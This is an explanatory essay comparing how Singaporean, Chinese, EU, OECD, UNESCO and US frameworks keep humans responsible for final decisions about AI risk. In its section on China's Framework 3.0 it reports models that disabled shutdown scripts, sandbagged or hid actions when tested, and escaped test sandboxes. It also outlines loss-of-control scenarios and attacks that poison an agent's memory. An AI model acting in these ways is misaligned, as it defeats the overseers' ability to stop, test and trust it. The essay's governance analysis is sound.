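# Human Final Authority over AI Risk Decisions in National Governance Frameworks

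## What it means for humans to have the final say

Human final authority is the principle in AI governance that people, rather than AI systems, should make the last decision about AI risk and bear responsibility for that decision. Governments and international organisations have written versions of it into their AI frameworks, some of which are binding law and others voluntary guidance. Their terms include human oversight, human determination, human control and human accountability, which do not all mean the same thing.

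A bank might use AI to assess loan applications. The system uses an applicant's income, credit history and reason for borrowing to estimate the likelihood of default, then recommends that the bank approve or refuse the loan. A loan officer may make the final decision, or the bank may act on the recommendations automatically, which leaves the decision to the system. A risk committee, the board or a regulator is more likely to decide whether the bank may use the system at all.

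A *decision by a system* is a choice that an AI system makes or proposes in use, such as refusing a loan. A *decision about a system* is a choice about whether the system's risk is acceptable, such as whether to train, release, restrict or stop it. *Final decision authority* is the power to make a decision that no AI system can make or reverse in the holder's place. A person can have this authority over one kind of decision but not the other. For example, a loan officer who signs every refusal may be unable to withdraw a model that has begun to refuse everyone from one district, while the bank's directors can withdraw the model but never see an application.

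The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes how the ride-hailing company Grab handles more than 5,000 trip allocations every minute. Grab concluded that no human could review so many, and that a poor allocation often poses little or no danger to life, so it let its model make each allocation and kept reviewing the model's performance. PDPC also advises organisations to give each deployed model an owner inside a department, who decides which models to deploy. In a company that does both, a person decides whether the model is used but does not decide individual trips.

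### Authority and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Ideally, the same person has both, but either can exist without the other.

Suppose the bank requires a loan officer to sign every refusal, allows a minute for each file, and does not explain how the model reached its score. If a court later finds a refusal discriminatory, the officer who signed it bears responsibility despite having had almost no authority over the decision. Researchers call such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, relay a warning from medicine that clinicians and even patients can become scapegoats for failures that began in an AI system's opaque behaviour. They conclude that merely adding a person to the process does not settle who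 is accountable and may open new gaps.

It is just as easy to give an organisation authority without responsibility. The developer, which built the bank's model, chooses the training data and decides when to release an update. But its contract may leave the bank to answer for every wrongful refusal, because the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Frameworks do not always close this gap. In its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018), the regulator PDPC advised companies on how to divide decisions between people and AI but expressly left legal liability aside.

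AI agents plan and act over several steps, for instance by updating a customer database or making a payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, states that humans must remain accountable but concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the lawyer Jia Yi Chan (2026) points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A company can therefore be held responsible for thousands of payments that no employee approved. That seems fair if the company chose to deploy the agent, set its limits and can stop it. The company then has authority over the system, though it exercises none over the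 single payment, whereas the loan officer with a minute per file has no authority over either the system or the individual decision.

"Human" accountability also may not fall on a particular person. In its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) describes humans as ultimately accountable, whereas Chan refers to organisations. Holding a company legally accountable leaves open which person inside it, if any, will have to explain a mistake.

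### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three phrases describe a person's role in relation to an AI system. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each decision. With a *human in command*, a person has authority over the system as a whole, including when and how anyone uses it. At the bank, these might be an officer who approves every loan, an officer who watches the approvals and halts unusual ones, and a manager who can switch the model off. The first two phrases concern decisions the system makes, while "in command", at least when writers use it carefully, concerns decisions about the system itself.

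Official usage is less tidy. PDPC's 2018 paper has no "on the loop" and no "in command". Its three modes are in, over and out of the loop:

- In the loop, the system suggests one or more options and a person makes the final decision.
- Over the loop, a person has already made a choice and the system suggests how to carry it out, as when a driver picks a destination and a navigation system proposes routes.
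- Out of the loop, the system decides automatically within scenarios that people fixed beforehand. A cleaning robot finds its own path, for example, but keeps out of the zones that its owner has marked as forbidden.

A company chooses the level of human involvement by weighing how probable and how severe the harm to a customer would be. If both are high, a human in the loop may be appropriate. PDPC added that a company that keeps a human in the loop may decide it need not tell customers much about its internal processes, since the decision is not automated. It therefore matters a great deal whether the employee makes the decision or only confirms the system's.

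Two years later, PDPC's *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020) defined the person "over the loop" differently, as a supervisor who can take over when the AI meets an unexpected scenario. This is close to what others call "on the loop". The example is still satellite navigation, but the driver's say moves from choosing the destination before the system acts, under the 2018 definition, to taking over while it is running. The meaning of "over the loop" in a Singaporean document may therefore depend on the document's date.

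The 2020 guide also describes the out-of-the-loop mode, in which the AI makes the final decision. PDPC suggested that companies consider this mode for product recommendations, which customers can ignore and where an error does little harm. A regulator can thus explicitly allow AI to make some final decisions, while people still choose which ones.

Kandikatla and Radeljić also match the form of human oversight to the level of risk, which they determine by rating each use of AI as low, medium or high on two scales. *Model influence* is how much weight the system's output carries relative to other evidence. *Decision consequence* combines the severity of a possible harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting an error before it does damage. In their examples, patient scheduling has medium influence and low consequence, so a human on the loop is enough. Predictions of which students will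 struggle have high influence and medium consequence, so teachers or counsellors should review them in the loop. Bank loans rate high on both scales and call for a human in command.

Their account of that last case combines two powers. A loan officer or risk manager reviews the system's recommendation and approves or overrides it, and the same person controls when the bank uses AI and can pause it on finding systemic bias. Most people would call reviewing each recommendation being in the loop, and the authors write elsewhere in the paper that credit approvals typically need in-the-loop review. Pausing the model, however, is a decision about the system. A bank could easily let its officers override single refusals but not pause the system, and a label that covers both powers would make this bank hard to distinguish from one that grants both.

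For agents, IMDA uses a finer scale with four levels. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval before significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can interrupt at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, the agent completes its task without approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. All four levels describe an agent already in use. The organisation makes the earlier decision to deploy it, which IMDA calls the "green light".

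### The principle in international texts

These terms reached national frameworks partly through three international documents. One of them, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group prepared, sets seven requirements. These include human agency and oversight, which organisations can achieve with a human in the loop, on the loop or in command, and accountability, which calls for auditing and for redress when things go wrong. The guidelines therefore put authority and responsibility under separate headings, and they do not require a person to approve every decision.

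Six weeks later the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, not a legally binding one. The original text said that those who build and run AI should put safeguards in place "such as capacity for human determination". In May 2024 ministers changed this to a capacity for "human agency and oversight". The new wording appears weaker, because a person can oversee a decision without making it. But the same revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. People could then reverse a system's decisions and also decide whether to keep it running. The OECD may have loosened its demand for human decisions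 in ordinary use while becoming more definite about the power to intervene. It changed little on responsibility, and both versions hold people and organisations accountable according to their roles.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which member states apply voluntarily, gives the fullest statement of what it means for humans to have the final say. Under it, it must always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a physical person or an existing legal entity. People may choose to rely on AI because it works well, and they may cede control to it in limited contexts, but the decision to cede it remains theirs. An AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". As a rule, AI systems should not be given life-and-death decisions. A human should make the final determination where a decision may involve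 life and death, or would be irreversible or hard to reverse.

Responsibility stays with humans without exception ("never"). Authority over life-and-death decisions stays with them "as a rule", and the drafters did not list the exceptions. For ordinary decisions, people may give up authority over individual cases if they choose to do so. On this reading, our bank could automate its loans, provided that people decided to automate them and somebody is responsible for the outcome. People could disagree about whether a refusal is "hard to reverse", since the bank can reconsider next month, but by then another buyer may have the house.

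National texts vary in how prominently they mention human oversight. In *Examples of international principles*, a side-by-side list from Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, the headings for Australia's principles and Singapore's testing framework include human oversight, while those for the United Kingdom's framework and Japan's social principles include accountability but not oversight. However, headings are weak evidence of what a text contains. The OECD principles' headings also lack the word "oversight", because the oversight clause is inside the principle on human rights and democratic values.

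### Four positions

Most of the debate falls into four positions, and a government can hold more than one. The first and most demanding, which China's frameworks officially express, is that humans should keep the final decision about AI risk, since control that people have given away may be hard to recover. The second, on which the EU AI Act rests, is that human attention is scarce and should go where an error would do the most harm. The third is that named people or organisations should be answerable for whatever a system does, whether or not anyone approved each act, so that those who can prevent harm have a reason to do so. The fourth concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It holds that the most important choice is whether to train, release or stop such a model, and that one party, whether the developer, the deployer or the state, must have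 the last word on it.

The disagreement is partly about scope and partly about whether people can do the oversight. A rule that humans make the final decision is easy to follow if it covers only decisions about systems, but unworkable if it covers every decision by a system that handles 5,000 trips a minute. Green argued in 2022, in a passage that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, that people cannot perform the oversight that policies ask of them, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. Green would rely on institutions instead. If reviewers mostly accept the machine's recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias, a human signature on each loan protects applicants less than it appears to.

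Authority to stop a system is worth little if the system does not stop, and definitions of a "controllable" system differ. Someone also has to hold that authority. A developer usually knows its model best and profits from releasing it. A state has less to gain from the release, but it may depend on the developer for most of what it knows about the risk.

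## Reserving the final decision for humans

Under the strictest of the four positions, people must make certain decisions, however well a machine might make them. China's Supreme People's Court took this position in a 2022 opinion on AI in the courts. It stated that AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge is responsible for the ruling. This rule does not depend on judges making fewer mistakes than software, so a better model would not change it. By contrast, a hospital might require doctors to confirm each diagnosis only until the software proves reliable.

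### Why fix the rule in advance

Someone who loses a case can demand the judge's reasons and appeal against them, and a judge who took a bribe can go to prison, but nobody can put an AI model on trial. In *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, Wang and Liu argue more generally that what people call trust in an AI system is only reliance on its expected performance. This reliance easily becomes a false sense of security because people cannot see how the system works and tend to project feelings onto it. If harm follows, the system cannot bear the blame because it is not a moral agent, and human responsibility is fragmented, which leaves a "responsibility gap". To close it, Wang and Liu call for "meaningful human control", which requires that the system's behaviour respond to human values and moral reasons and be traceable to people whose responsibilities are clear.

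This argument shows that somebody must answer for what an AI system does, but a company can do that without approving each decision, as Grab does with its trips. To justify reserving decisions for humans, one must add that some decisions can be answered for only by the person who made them. That is plausible for a prison sentence, but much less so for a ride across town. A judge who tells a prisoner that the software chose ten years, and that the court takes responsibility for its software, has given no reason for the ten years.

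The other argument is that people give decisions away gradually. Suppose our bank at first lets its model refuse only the most hopeless applications. The loan officers agree with its refusals nearly every time, so the bank lets it refuse doubtful applications too. Then a rival starts answering customers in seconds, and the bank lets the model approve loans as well. Each step saves money and does no visible harm, so a manager who judged it on its merits would probably allow it. Ten years later the bank still has the right to take the decision back, but it can't, because it employs nobody who has ever assessed a loan without the model. A rule that the directors had adopted at the start would have stopped this early, without anyone having to prove that a particular step was dangerous.

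Governments add to the pressure to delegate decisions to AI. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, according to the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. A government that wants such wide adoption within two years has a reason to settle beforehand which decisions AI agents may not make.

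If humans always make the final decision, they will sometimes decide worse or later than an AI system would have, and the rule prevents anyone from finding out when. Defenders accept this because they think people can relax an over-cautious rule later but may be unable to recover control from a capable system that resists them. This argument is strongest for rare, irreversible decisions. Applying it to every decision by every AI system would rule out most uses of AI. The effect of the rule therefore depends heavily on which decisions a government reserves, and for whom.

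### China's wording from 2021 to 2025

In September 2021, an expert committee set up by China's science ministry issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Under these norms, people keep full power to make their own decisions. They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may withdraw from an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. A separate norm makes humans ultimately responsible.

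Withdrawing from an AI system and halting it are different powers. A patient who stops talking to a hospital's chatbot affects only themselves. Halting the chatbot affects every patient, so the hospital would be very unlikely to let any one patient do it. The norms gave both powers to "humans" without distinguishing the people who use a system from those who run it.

Loss of control next appeared as a risk in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework lists loss of control last among the risks of using AI, under ethics, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans".

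The remedies were much more modest than the risk. TC260 recommended addressing ethical risks by filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination. It also wanted AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors to have effective emergency controls. Such controls would help an electricity company cut off a faulty system, but they would do little about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. None of the framework's four governance principles covered keeping AI under human control, although the 2021 norms already had.

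Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that TC260 made the scenario more specific: AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added trusted application and preventing loss of control to the governance principles at the front of the document, whereas a year earlier loss of control had appeared at the end of a list of risks. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

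The demand that humans make the final decision also dates from version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a new appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, with loss of control at the top. Under it, people should be able to control an AI system at its "critical stages" so that they keep "the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

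The rule requires humans to make the final decision only at "critical stages", so someone must first decide which stages are critical. If a bank counts the launch of its model as critical but not the refusal of a loan, it can automate every refusal and still comply.

The two emergency measures differ in a similar way. One-click control presumably means that a person presses the button. On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker suspends trading automatically once prices fall past a set level. If the AI version works like that, no human makes the decision to stop. This need not violate the principle, because people set the threshold in advance and an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a runaway system. But the authority to restart the system then matters a great deal, and the rule would have to reserve that for humans too.

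### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, states in principle 1.5 that China should strengthen its defences against prominent risks such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It should build a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and prevent abuse. The stated aim is to keep AI always under human control.

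In Chinese, that last phrase is the same as in the 2021 norms. President Xi Jinping had also used it, or something very close, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. The evidence behind the phrase had changed by 2026.

In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as a future problem. Two years later it cited industry reports of models that, when ordered to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Some models deliberately underperformed or concealed their actions after detecting that they were being tested. Others escaped an isolated test environment and broke into real external systems to raise their scores. TC260 concluded that, as models become more autonomous, such behaviour makes them harder to interrupt and safety tests less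 reliable. In its preface it also raised a longer-term concern that self-improving AI might develop at a speed and in a direction that people can neither foresee nor control.

Requiring human control over AI is less strict than requiring a human to make the final decision. Grab controls its allocation model, but the model still decides which driver gets the trip. Principle 1.5 would therefore permit AI systems to make many final decisions, as long as people can constrain and stop the systems. The stricter sentence about final decision-making authority comes from the appendix to version 2.0. The new version also has an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, now Appendix 3, but the principle on control at the front of the document uses the looser wording.

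TC260 gave more space to agents. Appendix 2, a risk management framework for them, runs to nine pages in Chinese, against two for the principles of trustworthy AI. In the body of the document TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

- Identity and permissions: an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its credentials, and it reaches data or tools that nobody meant it to use.
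- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands what its user wants, drifts from the task, or pursues a goal that an attacker has substituted.
- Tool use: the tools, plug-ins and services that the agent calls on may be malicious or return corrupted data.
- Memory: the agent keeps what it should have deleted, or acts on memories that are distorted or that someone has tampered with.

These risks can weaken human approval as a safeguard. Suppose an agent at our bank prepares a payment and asks an employee to confirm it. If an attacker has altered the supplier's account number in the agent's memory, the employee sees a normal invoice for the expected amount and approves it. The employee made the final decision, but everything they knew about the payment came from the agent. Control over an agent therefore has to include control over its permissions and sources, which an approval button does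 not provide.

### Who the humans are

Principle 1.5 does not specify who should hold the control it requires. Principle 1.3 comes closest, making developers, service providers and users each responsible for safety, with the government, industry bodies and the public supervising them. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, describes how officials and experts explained the division of responsibility when the framework came out. The government concentrates on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies carry the main responsibility and have to build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of checks that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

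Under this division, the company seems to make most decisions about its system, including the ordinary decision to launch it, within limits the state sets. Users' role is mainly to fulfil duties of their own. The division does not identify the "human" as a particular officer or committee with the power to say no.

TC260's arrangement of its advice makes it harder to identify who has the final decision. The first version of its framework had separate guidelines for each kind of party, whereas the second arranged them by stages in a system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 3.0 also goes by stages: research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. This probably suits engineers, who can look up the stage they are working on. But several parties may be active at one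 stage, and a guideline for operating a system does not settle whether the company that built it or the hospital that runs it has the last word.

Chinese regulators have been more definite about agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued implementation opinions on AI agents. The CAC explained that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times reports that, under the opinions, users should retain final authority over agents' autonomous decisions.

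A decision that somebody else can overrule is not fully autonomous, but an agent can act first and still leave the final decision to its user if the user can reverse the result. If an agent books the wrong hotel, the user has time to cancel. If it sends the user's savings to a fraudster, the user may be unable to get them back, and then has final authority only if the agent had to ask beforehand. Singapore's scale for agents addresses this by requiring approval before significant steps such as payments. A general right to the final decision gives developers less guidance, because it does not distinguish actions that a user can undo from those that need permission first.

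The user may also be the wrong person to protect. If a landlord uses an agent to choose among tenants, this rule gives the landlord the final decision but gives a rejected family no say. China's Personal Information Protection Law, binding since November 2021, covers part of that gap. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse to let an organisation make the decision solely by automated means.

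Later in May, TC260 published a guideline on ethics and safety in AI applications, with separate advice for developers, service providers and users. It includes advice on automated decision-making, bias and the effect of high-risk AI on human thinking and decisions. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), the guideline creates no new rules and summarizes existing law and common industry practice, mainly to help smaller companies. In it, TC260 ranks national interest and social order first, ahead of individual well-being. This ranking suggests that users would not have the final say if their choices conflicted with what the authorities regarded as social order.

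### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The narrowest decision reserved for humans is whether to use nuclear weapons, and it is the one on which China and the United States have agreed. According to the White House, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024. This was a political statement, without a treaty or any means of verification.

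The United States has gone somewhat further at home. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* had made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing such a decision. A later administration can drop that commitment on its own, but only Congress can change the policy in the act.

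Both arguments for a fixed rule are unusually strong for the decision to use nuclear weapons. The decision is extremely rare, so reserving it for humans has almost no effect on ordinary efficiency, and nobody can undo it. The pressure to delegate is also easy to foresee. If missiles arrive within half an hour, a government that fears losing its weapons on the ground will want to respond faster than people can deliberate, and it will be more tempted if it thinks its rival has already automated. A peacetime commitment by both sides weakens that temptation. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, so there is no doubt about who decided.

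But reserving the launch decision for humans covers only the last step. A president with a few minutes to decide relies on what the warning system reports, and the Lima statement did not mention warning systems. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false and reported it as a malfunction. His judgement mattered because he stood between the machine and the people who would have decided whether to launch. An agreement that reserves only the launch decision would allow a government to replace everyone in Petrov's position with AI. The 2022 review's promise to keep a human in the loop for actions "informing" the decision seems to forbid at least some of this.

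China raised the danger of miscalculation again in September 2026, when its deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reports.

### Guidance that may become binding

Outside the nuclear case, an obvious weakness of the Chinese example is that a company can ignore TC260's frameworks without breaking any law, whereas a rule meant to withstand commercial pressure should be hard to ignore. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, acknowledges that version 3.0 is not mandatory but calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. A company that departs from it would therefore be taking a risk even without a legal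 duty to follow it.

Sheehan and Singer give a stronger reply. They compare the framework with the voluntary risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding technical standards much faster. TC260 has already started turning its guidance into standards. In the first framework, it called for standards on labelling AI-generated content. Four months later it published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework, and some of the labelling standards were in effect within about a year of the framework's release. Ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

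AI companions followed a similar course. Version 2.0 of the framework had warned of emotional dependence on AI that behaves like a person. The CAC and four other agencies issued a final regulation on such services in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, ten months after the framework. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, found the regulation softer overall than the December 2025 draft but stricter in protecting children. Version 2.0 gave its readers early notice of the regulation, though it may not have caused it, since the same regulator guided both and could have acted anyway.

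Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, observed that the CAC had not rushed into new binding law after its rules on generative AI and had kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The companion regulation has since shown that the CAC will still legislate when it sees a definite harm. The legislature has also amended the Cybersecurity Law to support AI and widen enforcement, with effect from 1 January 2026, as Inside Privacy reports in *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI*.

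The reply is therefore only partly convincing. An inspector can see whether a company has complied with rules on labels and companions. Compliance with "Humans retain the final decision-making authority" is much harder to check, because a company can show that an employee signed even if it left the decision to the machine. The opinions on agents come closest to putting the principle into practice, but they are a policy document rather than a statute. To turn the principle into a standard, TC260 would have to specify which decisions it covers, what the human must know, and how much time the human must have.

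### Whose control

The more serious objection is that "human" control may mean control by the Chinese Communist Party. Sheehan and Singer write of the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". On that reading, the party wants the final say over AI for much the same reasons it wants it over newspapers and banks. They point out that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The 2026 ethics guideline fits their reading, since its order of priorities puts the nation first and the individual later.

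This most weakens the argument from accountability, which relied on being able to make a person give reasons and face consequences. Chinese voters cannot remove the party, which also leads the courts. The argument from resisting pressure is weaker too, since a rule set in advance restrains only those who cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient, and the party can. The concern about losing control to machines is almost unaffected. A government that cares only about its own power has strong reason to prevent an AI system from taking it, and ordinary people would benefit from that caution even though nobody had consulted them.

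The objection also doesn't apply to everything in the Chinese documents, which give individuals the right to refuse a solely automated decision and give users authority over their agents. It might be fair to say that Chinese rules give individuals a say over decisions by AI systems that affect them, but leave decisions about the systems themselves to companies supervised by the party-state. Democracies also leave most decisions about systems to companies and regulators, but their courts can overrule the regulator and their voters can replace the government that appointed it.

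Those who write about the risk may not consider it a high priority. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. CNA, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), similarly found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Even version 3.0 calls promoting innovation the first priority, though it also makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal.

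The think tank's ranking weakens the position less than it seems to, because a fixed rule is a form of insurance, and people buy insurance against events they think unlikely. The ranking also predates much of what worried TC260 in 2026. That September, China's AI regulator flagged loss-of-control risks, according to a later issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A low priority would do real harm if it limited the money and staff available for testing, because people cannot make the final decision well without knowing what a system is likely to do. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's technical support centre, said after the release of version 3.0 that China still urgently needed regular specialist testing of how well models' safety guardrails work, 央广网 reported.

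## Matching human oversight to the level of risk

Reserving a decision for humans takes little effort when the decision is as rare as launching a nuclear weapon. Most decisions AI systems make are frequent and minor, and people who have to check every one will not check any of them well. People who want to match oversight to risk start from this limit on human attention.

Suppose our bank receives 4,000 loan applications a day and has ten officers, each with seven hours to review them. They have about a minute per application, which is too short to do much more than accept the model's result. If the bank sends them only the 200 refusals that would hurt applicants most, they have 21 minutes for each. They can then phone the applicant, look at a payslip that wasn't in the model's data, and reach a different result.

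The value of a review is roughly the chance that the system is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the harm prevented. If a ride-hailing model allocates one trip in twenty poorly, a reviewer would catch half of these errors, and each error costs somebody two dollars, then reviewing a trip is worth five cents. If a bank's model wrongly refuses one mortgage in fifty, a loan officer would also catch half, and a wrongful refusal costs a family 10,000 dollars, then each review is worth 100 dollars. These figures are invented, and experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers catch half of all errors. But the gap comes almost entirely from the size of the harm, so it would remain large even if the other numbers changed quite a lot.

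Reversibility matters because a mistake that is soon corrected usually does less harm than a permanent one. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires the European Commission to weigh how easily an outcome could be corrected when it considers adding a use to the Act's high-risk list. The Commission must also weigh how severe the harm could be and whether a person could override the system. It may not treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

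### What the developer must build in

The Act bans a few practices and places heavy duties on high-risk systems and much lighter ones on the rest. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and the courts. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so our bank's model is high-risk whether the customer wants 500 euros or 500,000. It excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

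Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Where technically feasible, the developer can build safeguards into the system, such as a screen that shows which factors lowered an applicant's score. The developer can also specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of every refused mortgage application.

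The developer must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A loan officer might need to know that the model saw few self-employed people in training.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. An officer should know whether a score of 30 means a 30 percent chance of default or 30 points out of 100.
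- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

What counts as a safe state depends on the system. A loan model can simply stop, which only delays applications. Abruptly stopping a system that balances an electricity grid could cause a blackout, so its developer has to work out in advance how to hand over control safely.

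An officer who overrides a refusal changes only that decision. Pressing the stop button is closer to deciding whether the system should be used, but Article 14 does not give the officer the power to keep it off if a manager wants it back on. The article also does not require a person to approve each decision. A bank could automate every refusal and still comply, provided that a competent person could step in, because Article 14 does not specify how often anyone must do so.

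The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans. The stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Their errors will overlap, because both look at the same blurry picture and both know what the system concluded. If each wrongly accepts one false match in ten, both will therefore accept more than the one in a hundred expected if their errors were independent. The Act's preamble also allows the system's operator to be one of the two.

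EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception covers some of the people whom an error could harm most. Judging proportionality here means weighing the burden on the police as well as the danger to the person on camera. Article 26 restores some protection. When the police use such a system on recorded footage, they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on its output.

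### What the deployer must do

Article 26 mainly sets out the duties of the deployer. Our bank must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) points out that the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. This freedom is useful to a small lender, but it also lets the bank decide how many files an officer must clear in an hour. "Support" might include enough time, though the article does not mention time.

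The bank has further duties once the model is running:

- It must make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them.
- It must monitor the model and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if it holds them.
- It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.
- If it has reason to think that the model endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend its use.

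The duty to suspend applies to the whole system and falls on the bank rather than the loan officer. If the bank does nothing, a regulator can order it to act. Wang describes the EU's arrangement as mixed but leaning towards the developer, which sets the limits within which the deployer operates.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, according to the legal news service Mondaq, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope. The law firm Cobalt says a practical reason for the delay was that the technical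 standards, the procedures for checking compliance and the Commission's guidelines were unfinished.

According to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a loan model in November 2027 could run it for years without Article 14 applying. This is odd for a law based on risk, since an old model may well be more dangerous than a new one.

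### When a score is already the decision

Until then, applicants in the EU depend mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the refusal of an online credit application.

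An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The United Kingdom kept the article after leaving the EU but has since loosened it.

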